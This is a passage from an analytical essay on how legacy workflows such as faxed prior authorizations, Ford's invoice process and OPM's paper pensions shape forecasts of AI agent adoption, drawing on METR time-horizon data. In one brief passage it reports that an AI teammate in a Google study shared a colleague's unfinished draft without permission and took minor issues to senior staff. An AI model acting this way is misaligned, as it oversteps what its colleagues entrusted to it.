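| Redesign the process | Management time, new rules and changed jobs | Everyone who loses a task or a control | The removed step turns out to have been useful |
| Replace the old system | Years of work, moving the data, retraining | The system's owner, though partners must adapt | The new software repeats the old process |

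In the back scan example, an agent using the old channel reads the physiotherapist's faxed record, fills in the payer's form and phones to ask about progress. The clinic could start using the agent within weeks, but the patient waits nearly as long as before because the payer's reviewer still needs days. The payer may also refuse to discuss a case with a machine.

With an API, the clinic's EHR queries the payer's system to find out whether the scan needs approval and which documents to send. The decision goes straight into the chart, so nobody has to retype it or phone about it. The physiotherapist's record still arrives by fax because that office isn't connected.

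A redesign could remove the request altogether. The payer might stop requiring permission from doctors whose requests it nearly always approves, and check a sample of their scans afterwards. This would eliminate most of the nine steps and most of the agent's job, but the payer would have to accept sometimes paying for an unnecessary scan.

Finally, the payer could replace the old database that made an API difficult to build. If the payer still requires proof of physiotherapy and accepts it by fax, the patient may notice no difference.

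### Removing steps before automating them

Hammer (1990) made the best-known argument for redesign in *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate*. He complained that companies used computers to speed up procedures they should have abolished.

Hammer's main example was Ford, which employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. These employees compared each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and spent most of their time on cases where the three disagreed. (The overdue invoice that puzzled Suchman's accounting clerk was a case of this kind.) Ford planned to cut the department by 20% with better computers, but then learned that Mazda did the same work with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford's department was about five times the size it should have been.

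Ford abolished the invoice. Buyers entered each order in a shared database, and a clerk at the loading dock checked deliveries against it. If the goods matched an order, the clerk accepted them and the computer prepared the payment. If not, the goods went back. The new process compared three pieces of information instead of 14. The number of staff fell by 75% where Ford introduced the new process.

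An AI agent in Ford's old department could have investigated mismatches much faster than a clerk. That would have looked like a success, even though the mismatches would have kept occurring.

Hammer's other main case, the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, passed each application through as many as 30 steps and 19 people, which typically took 5 to 25 days. It then gave each application to one "case manager" with better software, and the average time fell to between two and five days. Another insurer had estimated that staff worked on an application for only 17 minutes of the 22 days it spent in process, so doing that work faster would hardly have shortened the wait.

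Hammer sold advice on reengineering and chose successful examples, so his article can't show how often the approach works. It describes reengineering as "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result." According to a later assessment in strategy+business, the methods weren't new but could work extremely well in companies whose departments had been isolated from one another.

A clinic and a payer don't share a boss the way departments in one company do. Ford's suppliers also had to adapt, and at least one kept printing invoices for its own accounts and then threw them away. Ford was a big enough customer to ask for such changes, but a clinic with three doctors can't tell an insurer to stop asking for a form.

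Slow negotiations over a redesign are a good reason to automate the existing process first. An agent can start work in the meantime, and the clinic can stop the trial if it goes badly. The agent's records may show where requests get stuck, which a redesign team would otherwise have to find out by hand. Savings from the agent might also pay for the redesign. The danger is that nobody will bother to change the old process once the agent makes it tolerable.

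### What robots did for redesign

RPA gives some idea of which happens in practice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Five Robotic Process Automation Risks to Avoid* described some companies that used robots to free money for large redesigns and others that used them to get "a bit of breathing room". Oliver Wyman's *RPA And Y2K* warned that spending on robot repairs could delay the replacement of old systems. Both compared robots to the critical spreadsheets that staff had built around old software after 2000, which companies then spent years tracking down. Neither article offered data, and they match almost word for word in places, so they count as one opinion.

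The cases described earlier suggest that robots prolong the use of existing systems. O2 and the hospital in Taiwan simplified their processes before they built the robots, so the robots' savings can't have paid for that work. O2 chose robots because they would pay off sooner than a conventional system, and five years later it was still adding them to its existing software. HUD and GSA couldn't reliably show how many hours they had saved, so they had no clear surplus to use elsewhere.

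O2 may still have chosen well, since an old system that works, with a cheap robot attached, may be better than an expensive new one. But if an institution plans to fund a redesign from an agent's savings, someone has to measure those savings and set the money aside. Saving 50 people at a clinic ten minutes a day each won't pay for a new database unless the clinic then pays for fewer hours of work or earns more from the time.

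### Why fax outlived the paper chart

The United States tried replacement on a national scale under HITECH, a 2009 law through which the government paid hospitals to adopt EHRs. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes a study of 4,268 hospitals that could get the money and 851 that couldn't. Once payments began, the yearly increase in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 among the others. The rise was about 8 points larger among eligible hospitals. This is fairly strong evidence that the subsidy of about $21 billion worked, since both groups had the same improvements in software.

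According to *Blockchain Technology for Healthcare*, the share of hospitals with at least a basic EHR rose from 9% in 2008 to 96% in 2015, but record sharing between organisations lagged behind.

The most likely explanation is that a hospital can install an EHR by itself but needs other providers' cooperation to exchange records. David Blumenthal, who had just stepped down as head of the government's health IT programme, called exchange a team sport in Scientific American's *Electronic health records face human hurdles more than technological ones*. A doctor with perfect software gains nothing if none of the colleagues receiving referrals can or will use theirs. Blumenthal added that many hospital finance chiefs thought it "totally crazy" to make it easier for competitors to win their patients.

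Later research supports Blumenthal's account of competition, though it found only associations. *The relationship between hospital and ehr vendor market dynamics* found that competition between hospitals seemed to be the main obstacle to having a regional exchange organisation at all, while competition between EHR vendors may have kept hospitals from joining one.

Common rules can reduce the number of agreements that institutions need to exchange records. *Health information exchange policies of 11 diverse health systems* credits the EHR company Epic with requiring every member of its exchange network to accept the same terms. Fifty hospitals that negotiated in pairs would need 1,225 agreements (50 × 49 ÷ 2), but with common terms each hospital signs once. Faxing has always had a similar advantage because nobody has to negotiate terms before sending a fax.

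### The US rule on prior authorization APIs

The federal government is now trying to make payers connect. The rule, CMS-0057-F, comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency responsible for both programmes. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the children's insurance programme CHIP, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace. It leaves out drugs, and its list of payers doesn't include ordinary employer plans. CMS's *Electronic Prior Authorization* sets out the main dates:

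| Date | What payers must do |
|---|---|
| During 2026 | Decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, and give a reason for each denial |
| 31 March 2026 | Publish their first yearly figures on prior authorization |
| 2027 | Offer the prior authorization API, and APIs that share data with patients, clinics and other payers |

The API deadline is 1 January 2027 for most payers. CMS set it after payers and others commented on the proposed rule, according to CMS's *Prior Authorization*. Through the API, a payer must approve the request, deny it with a specific reason or ask for more information, as Healthcare Finance News reports. An older regulation requires a different message format for these requests, but officials said they wouldn't enforce it against organisations that use only the new format.

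The deadline appears to be unchanged. In an undated guide, the software vendor blueBriX wrote that it knew of no delay to the rule and no lawsuit that had paused it. It is less certain that clinics will use the APIs. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* explains that they don't have to and may keep sending requests by other means. Pennic (2026) reported on a February survey in *The Prior Auth Panic*, under a headline that providers were stalling.

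HITECH paid each hospital for software it could use alone, and CMS-0057-F obliges payers but not hospitals. In April 2026, CMS proposed giving hospitals bonus points in a Medicare reporting programme for using electronic prior authorization in 2027, and making the measure compulsory in 2028. Another proposal from the same month would extend the API to drugs given as medical treatment and require electronic requests for pharmacy drugs, both by October 2027.

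In June 2025, 58 insurers also pledged to adopt the standard APIs, answer more requests immediately and require prior authorization for fewer services. The last pledge is the closest to Hammer's advice, because eliminating a request also eliminates the need for an agent to handle it. By April 2026, according to CMS, leading plans were citing an estimated 11% reduction in prior authorizations "in some cases". The figure comes from the insurers, and "in some cases" suggests that others achieved less.

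### The retirement files in the mine

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which administers federal employees' pensions, recently redesigned a paper process and published monthly figures on the result. OPM credits the improvement to a shared online application, not to AI agents, so the case is evidence only about the effect of redesign.

For decades, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has processed pensions in a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania. *200 Feet Underground* (Kupor, 2025) describes 600 employees working by hand among 26,000 filing cabinets. Three modernisation projects, from the 1980s to the 2000s, cost about $130 million and failed. Kupor, OPM's director, thinks they concentrated on scanning old documents without reforming the process that produced them.

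A retiring employee used to fill in paper forms, which went by post to the employer's personnel office, then to the payroll provider, and finally to OPM at the mine. OPM's *Welcome to The Office* puts the delay before OPM received an application at 45 to 90 days for slow or complex cases. Anything missing could add another 30 to 60 days.

OPM began moving new retirement applications online in May and June 2025. The employee, the personnel office, the payroll provider and OPM now work on the same electronic record. On 30 June 2026, which OPM called the "Last Day of Paper", it announced that employees can complete the application with their personnel office before they leave. It also announced that it will start processing applications before the final payroll figures arrive, and correct the pension later if needed.

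The backlog first grew from 13,844 applications in November 2024 to 48,396 a year later, after a programme that encouraged federal employees to resign led to a surge in retirements (Government Executive, 2025). It peaked at 65,237 in February 2026 and fell to 8,814 in September, the lowest figure in at least 14 years, according to My Federal Retirement's *OPM Retirement Backlog Falls Below 10,000 in September 2026* (2026).

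How much of the fall did the redesign cause? The monthly figures from OPM, combined with My Federal Retirement's totals for the year, allow a rough answer:

| Period | Applications received per month | Applications processed per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 21,400 | 12,100 |
| March to September 2026 | 10,400 | 16,800 |

The monthly balance improved by about 15,700 applications. About 11,000 of that, or 70%, came from the drop in new applications after the surge ended, and the rest came from faster processing. The online system can't directly account for all of the faster processing, because OPM also completed more paper applications, going from 7,065 in October 2025 to 11,420 in March 2026. The online system may have freed staff to work on paper, or OPM may have reassigned people or paid overtime.

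It apparently did this with fewer people. According to Nextgov's *House Dems* (2026), lawmakers complained that OPM's explanation of the delays left out a large loss of staff in its retirement division. In an earlier recovery, OPM used new technology and extra staff at busy times to cut a backlog of 36,000 in 2022 to within 2,000 of its target of 13,000 (Government Executive, 2025).

Online applications move faster, averaging 59 days in October 2026 compared with 150 for paper ones, according to OPM's *Retirement Processing Status*. Part of that gap probably reflects old paper cases left over from the flood. OPM's times also leave out some of the wait. FedManager's *It Can’t Perform Miracles* reports that 107,000 applications were in the online system at one point, about twice as many as were waiting at OPM itself. Many still needed work from personnel or payroll offices. The *Letter to OPM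 Regarding Retirement Processing Delays* from Rep. James Walkinshaw's office asks how OPM accounts for such delays.

Four months after the Last Day of Paper, 1,583 of October's 10,329 new applications (15%) still arrived on paper, because some agencies and payroll offices hadn't changed their own processes. OPM has authority over federal pensions and a single set of rules, but it couldn't get every partner to switch on the same day. The mine also holds about 400 million old pages, which employees called runners fetch when a pensioner has a query. OPM has begun a project to scan these pages, this time after changing the process.

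OPM's plan for its telephones instead keeps the old channel. At busy times the agency could answer fewer than one call in four, and in June it planned to have AI agents answer some calls. In November, NJTODAY.NEWS's *OPM watchdog says agency's shrinking workforce is its top challenge* (2026) reported the inspector general's finding that pensioners still faced long waits and unanswered calls. OPM staff had told the inspector general that they worried about AI spreading faster than the agency could oversee it.

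### Companies that changed their work for agents

Consultants widely recommend redesigning work around AI. In *Healthcare Payers Don't Have an AI Problem. They Have an Infrastructure Problem*, Brewer and Goyal (2026) argue that payers add AI as separate tools when they should rebuild the workflow, including who makes which decision. Both work for KPMG, which sells such projects, and they give no figures.

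In a March 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, workflow redesign had the strongest link, among 25 company characteristics, with whether generative AI affected operating profit. Only 21% of respondents whose companies used the technology said they had fundamentally redesigned any workflows. In a second survey that November, the companies reporting the largest benefits were nearly three times as likely as the rest to have done so.

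This is only a correlation, and redesign may not have caused any of the profit. Well-run companies may be better at both redesigning processes and making a profit. Good early results may also give a company the money for a redesign. The same managers reported both the redesign and the benefit, and someone who has just reorganised a department has reasons to think it went well. An insurer with 20 regional offices could run a better test by giving all of them the same agent, redesigning the process in ten chosen at random, and comparing how long patients wait.

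Demirer and colleagues' work on adjacent steps gives the recommendation some independent support, because it suggests that a company can gain by rearranging its steps. But their model doesn't include the cost of rearranging them.

### Rewriting old software with AI

AI may change the choice among the four responses by making replacement cheaper. Much old software survives because few people understand it and a rewrite would take years. Models can now explain such code and translate it into a modern language.

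*Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (2025) reports that three developers carried out 39 migrations in a year, with AI writing about three-quarters of the code changes. The developers estimated that using AI halved the time the migrations took. Models have improved a great deal since, so the saving should now be larger.

Google's code was a favourable case, though, because the company could test the changes automatically. An insurer's claims system from the 1980s may have no tests, and the code may be the only complete record of the rules. The insurer can instead run thousands of past claims through the old and new versions and investigate every difference. An agent can do much of that work, but someone at the insurer must still decide whether an odd result is a mistake or follows a rule that a contract requires. If the insurer keeps every old result, it gets the old process in a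 newer programming language, which is what Hammer warned against.

Cheaper programming also helps with APIs, since an agent can write the code that connects to an old database while the database stays in place. Small clinics and payers would benefit most because they can least afford programmers. But institutions still have to agree to share records, and competing hospitals that don't want to won't start just because the software is cheaper.

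### More requests and more appeals

People make more requests when each one takes almost no effort. A clinic that spends 20 minutes of staff time on each request has a reason not to send hopeless ones, but its agent has no such reason unless someone supplies it.

Appeals could grow fastest because clinics and patients now make so few. Suppose a payer receives 1,000 requests a day and denies 120, the 12% rate KFF found in Medicare Advantage. If clinics appeal 12 denials and each appeal takes a reviewer half an hour, the payer needs six hours of review a day. If agents appeal all 120, it needs 60 hours for the same 1,000 requests. The new rule makes such appeals easier to automate because payers must now give a specific reason for every denial, which an agent can answer.

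Many of these extra appeals would be justified, since most Medicare Advantage appeals already succeed. The denials that nobody appeals are probably correct more often, but if even a third of the extra 108 appeals succeeded, 36 more patients a day would get treatment that the payer had wrongly refused. The effort of appealing had stood in these patients' way, so removing it helps them.

Waste arises when both the payer and the clinic automate. A payer that receives more requests can have its agent ask for more documents, and the clinic's agent will send them. Neither side spends much on the exchange, but the patient waits through each round. Human review still limits the speed of the process, because the 58 insurers also promised that medical professionals would review every clinical denial. The insurers' progress in cutting requests is also easy to lose, since a 12% rise after an 11% reduction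 brings the total almost back to where it started.

A fee or a daily limit would reduce the number of requests but would also stop justified ones. Letting the clinic's agent check the payer's exact criteria before it sends a request would be better, because the agent could then drop a hopeless request or add a missing document. The best option is to stop requiring requests that payers almost always approve, since reviewing them rarely changes what happens to the patient.

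### Whether redesign removes useful checks

Old processes contain protections that nobody designed. For example, a clerk may spot a wrong dose while retyping a medication list, and VA staff left referrals open against the rules. A redesign team that sees only the official steps could remove both protections without knowing they existed.

Hammer partly anticipated this. He recommends asking why each step exists, for instance whether a manager's signature is "a control mechanism or a decision point", and building controls into the new process. Ford's dock clerk, who sent back goods that nobody had ordered, was such a control, and probably a better one than an accountant who found the discrepancy weeks later. But asking why a step exists only works if somebody knows, and those people may have left. Congress's auditors found that 57% of the employees leaving OPM had at least 11 years of federal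 service, according to MeriTalk.

The objection is therefore a good reason to redesign carefully, but not to keep every step. Informal checks depend on who is at work that day, and they often fail, as the unprocessed NHS letters showed. A clinic can see what a step catches by running the old and new processes side by side for a few weeks and recording every problem that only the old one finds. If the retyping clerk catches three wrong doses, the new process needs a dose check. Rare problems may not turn up in that time, so the clinic should also ask experienced staff what they look for.

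It also matters whether the institution can undo a mistake. OPM can safely start a pension before the payroll figures arrive because it can adjust a later payment. A payer could approve routine back scans at once and review a sample afterwards, since the worst result is usually an unnecessary scan. But a change to a patient's medication has to be checked before the dose is given.

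## What legacy workflows imply for forecasts of agent adoption

How fast AI agents spread through clinics and payers depends partly on whether these institutions must redesign their work first or can add agents to the work as it is. Forecasters disagree about this, often because they have different views of organisations rather than of AI.

### Three forecasts

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but only after people had built useful applications and organisations had adapted to them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course, with organisations setting the pace. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that this will happen "over decades".

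Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep this view of the pace but expect AI's capabilities to continue improving quickly. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to know how to make trials faster. By the same reasoning, a payer's fax line is an obstacle to remove, not a permanent limit on agents.

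In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI developers to produce a "drop-in remote worker" by around 2027. A company would onboard this agent like a new employee, and it would use the company's existing software and chat channels. Weaker AI tools take a lot of work to integrate, which slows their adoption. A drop-in worker would need much less, so Aschenbrenner thought the economic effect could arrive in a sudden jump.

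Some people expect new firms to overtake old ones. *Power and Prediction* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) argues that AI is most valuable when a company redesigns its whole system around it. Established companies find this hard, because a redesign takes power away from some of the people who would have to agree to it. A new insurer, for example, could start without an old database or a department that handles faxes.

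### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The usual evidence for slow change comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. In a typical factory of the 1890s, a steam engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many of the first owners to use electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The biggest gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and about half by 1920. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations opened.

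An agent that reads incoming faxes and sends new ones is rather like an electric motor turning the old shafts in a factory built for steam. Clinics could change faster than those factories did, because they can rent an agent by the month, while factory owners waited because their old buildings still worked and new ones were expensive. But dependence on others could slow clinics down. A clinic can't stop faxing until its payers and other doctors do, whereas an owner could rebuild a factory without asking anyone else.

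The spread of electronic health records suggests that the second difference matters a lot. Nearly all American hospitals adopted them within a few years once the government paid for software they could use alone, but record sharing between hospitals lagged. A forecast of "over decades" therefore looks too slow for changes that one institution can make alone, but it could be right for changes that need many partners.

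David's history also gives some support to the forecast about new firms. Fast-growing industries such as tobacco and electrical machinery were among the first to benefit because they were building new plants anyway. But a new clinic must deal with existing payers from its first day, and a new insurer needs contracts with doctors who send faxes. New firms probably have the best chance where one company can run the whole process, as when an insurer employs its own doctors.

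Something similar may be happening inside existing companies. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives told him a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, and that this had led to infighting and strain instead of a company-wide boom. These are impressions, not measurements, but a tiny team could plausibly produce work faster than the legal department can approve it.

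*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a major new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Companies spend heavily on retraining staff and redesigning work, and official statistics count that spending but largely miss the valuable know-how it creates. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found such a dip among American manufacturers after they adopted AI. The losses were greater at older firms, while earlier adopters tended to recover. The study's data end in 2021, so they cover older kinds of AI, not agents built on language models.

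Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the upswing of the J-curve had begun, citing estimated US productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics later reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the previous two years' range. Productivity changes for many reasons, so neither figure can confirm or rule out an upswing. The J-curve is also hard to disprove early on, because productivity would look flat at first whether or not a rise was coming.

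### Agents as new employees

Aschenbrenner's comparison of an agent to a new employee is reasonable, because institutions hire staff all the time without rebuilding their systems. If an agent could do everything a remote clerk does, including phoning a payer and entering a login code, a missing API would hardly matter.

Agents haven't reached that point. Mollick describes a study in which Google researchers put an AI teammate on more than 20 teams for five months, with its own account and the same access as a colleague. It did a lot of useful work. But when someone asked in passing how a poster was going, it shared a draft that the poster's owner wasn't ready to show anyone. It also took minor problems to senior people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects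 of its employees.

Even a perfect drop-in worker wouldn't make a payer answer sooner, just as hiring an excellent clerk doesn't. A clinic would still want one if it cost less than the clerk. Aschenbrenner and Narayanan could therefore both be right, but about different things. Agents might do most of a clinic's paperwork within a few years while patients wait almost as long as before. Forecasters of "adoption" have to specify whether they are predicting how much of the work agents will do or how long patients will wait.

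### Task length and messiness

Many forecasts of what agents will be able to do rely on a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. Agents then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve for each agent:

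P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success, so METR calls *h* the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs.

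The 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, which matters to a clinic that can't have half its requests come out wrong. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

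The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

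Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works and whether the agent has limited resources. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But over time they improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, and their progress showed no sign of levelling off.

This is encouraging for anyone who expects agents to cope with real institutions, but even the messier tasks were self-contained and a computer could score them. None required an agent to wait for a payer to respond. Agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information without being prompted. Both are common in prior authorization, where a payer's objection may arrive days after the agent sends the request.

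METR's November update included some work that a computer can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of a prior authorization is easier to check, since a form either has the right code or doesn't. An appeal letter is harder to check than the form because it has to persuade a reviewer.

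### How well clean tasks predict real work

Some AI companies have begun to publish how well agents perform on the companies' own work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. This puts their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, at a few hours, far below METR's figure of a working week. The agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

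*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used a general index of AI ability to estimate the same models' METR-style horizon at 80% success. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure (which works out at about 12 minutes).

Part of this gap may come from whose working time was measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens its measure to the time a new employee or freelance contractor would need without knowing the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on tasks from METR's own code, and that the agents' results matched the contractors' times. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own researchers would take, this difference could explain much of the 33-fold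 gap. A similar gap is likely in a clinic, because the clerk an agent would replace may have ten years of experience.

How long a handicap delays agents depends on whether it stays constant. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents can make up a 33-fold handicap in five doublings, or about 18 months. Slower growth in the horizon delays them much longer. In an extrapolation by Kwa and colleagues, halving the horizon delayed agents' ability to do month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while making each doubling take twice as long delayed it by 4.8 years.

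METR's messiness results suggest that messy work reduces agents' performance by a constant amount. Naam argues that agents' time horizons also grow more slowly on such work, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much less between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months at one company isn't much data, but forecasters need this kind of evidence because they can't tell from a new record on clean tasks whether the gap between clean and messy work is closing.

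### Adoption in late 2026

A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. In Peck's *AI's anti-change agents* (2026), executives said that most companies had given workers AI tools but hadn't worked out what to do next.

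None of the surveys can show that legacy workflows caused these modest numbers. A firm counts as using AI whether one employee asks a chatbot to tidy up emails or an agent handles every claim. Computing firms have less paper than hospitals, but they also have more programmers, and AI is especially good at programming. A firm without AI may have privacy worries or no obvious use for it. Profits could stay flat because the tools cost as much as they save, or because competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers.

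Clinics could run a better test around January 2027, the federal deadline for payers' APIs. The rule covers Medicare Advantage but not ordinary employer plans. A clinic could give one agent requests for both kinds of plan and record how many it completes without staff before and after the deadline. If completion rises much more for Medicare Advantage, the API is probably the reason, since the agent, the staff and the EHR are the same for both. The test would be weaker if an insurer opened its API to employer plans at the same time.

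### A forecast in two parts

Without such a test, a forecaster can split the process into the parts that improve as the model improves and the parts that don't, and estimate each from different evidence.

| Part of the process | Examples in a prior authorization | Evidence for an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Improves with the model | Reading a faxed record, finding the right page in a portal, remembering a membership number | Strict end-to-end scores on similar work, and how fast they rise |
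| Doesn't improve with the model | A payer's refusal to accept electronic requests, a legal duty to have a clinician review denials, a form the patient must fill in at the clinic, days in a queue | Legal deadlines, contracts and past rates of change |

The method has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that somebody can check later, such as the share of requests that go from order to decision without anyone at the clinic stepping in.
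2. Go through a sample of recent cases and mark every point that would still need a person, or a wait, if the model made no mistakes.
3. Estimate the two parts separately for the date of the forecast.
4. Combine them. For the share of cases, multiply the share with no outside obstacle by the agent's success rate on those cases. For the duration, add the agent's time to the waiting that remains.

Agent capabilities and institutional workflows can change at very different speeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, reports that forecasts for software made in January 2026 felt much too conservative within about a month. Over the last three editions of CAQH's index, the fully electronic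 share of prior authorizations rose by only four or five percentage points from one edition to the next.

Some items will move from one part to the other. A phone call to a payer, for example, moves from the second part to the first once agents can make it and the payer will talk to them. Better models can also speed up institutions, for instance by making an API cheaper to build. A forecaster should therefore review the cases every year or so.

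### Prior authorization under slow and fast assumptions

The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts, of the share of prior authorization requests that a clinic's agent might complete by the end of 2027 without anyone at the clinic intervening.

The first part starts from HealthAdminBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed 38% of prior authorization tasks in April 2026. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes extrapolating as if an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The success rate is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*h*, where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A 38% success rate means the task is about 1.4 times as long as the horizon. The slow assumption is that the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did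 until 2025. After twenty months, the horizon would be 7.2 times as long and the agent would succeed 88% of the time. Under the fast assumption, a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would succeed 98% of the time.

In the slow version of the second part, the fully electronic share of requests keeps rising at its recent pace, from 40% in 2024 to 54% in 2027. If 60% of those requests also need no doctor's signature, missing record or other human help, the agent could handle 32% of all requests. In the fast version, 80% of requests are fully electronic and 90% of those need no other help, so the agent could handle 72%. The 60%, 80% and 90% figures are invented.

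| Agent's success on open requests | Slow institutions (32% open) | Fast institutions (72% open) |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (no progress since April 2026) | 12% | 27% |
| 88% (slow progress) | 28% | 63% |
| 98% (fast progress) | 31% | 71% |

Slow progress in models alone raises the share from 12% to 28%, and fast change in institutions alone raises it to 27%. Improving the models further, from 88% to 98% success, adds fewer than ten percentage points in either column. A flawless agent couldn't exceed 32% in one column or 72% in the other.

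The slow column may be too pessimistic, because it counts every request through a payer's web portal as closed to agents. A payer that gave agents their own accounts could quickly make many of these requests accessible to them. The success rates may be too optimistic. The half-life rule spreads failures evenly, but agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same cases, and the last difficult ones could take much longer to solve. HealthAdminBench also leaves out incoming faxes, phone calls and login codes.

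Waiting times can be divided the same way. Suppose a clinic takes two days to prepare a request and an agent cuts this to an hour. If the institutions involved are slow, getting a missing record takes another three days, getting a doctor's signature takes one, and the payer takes the full seven days that the federal rule allows, so the agent cuts the total from 13 days to about 11. If they are fast, the record is already in the chart, no signature is needed, and the payer answers in a day, so the agent cuts the total from three days to about one.

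The agent saves nearly two days in both cases, but that is about 15% of the slow process and almost two-thirds of the fast one. Clinics whose partners are already digital would see the largest percentage reductions and might adopt agents first. Forecasters who extrapolated from those clinics would overestimate the results at other clinics.
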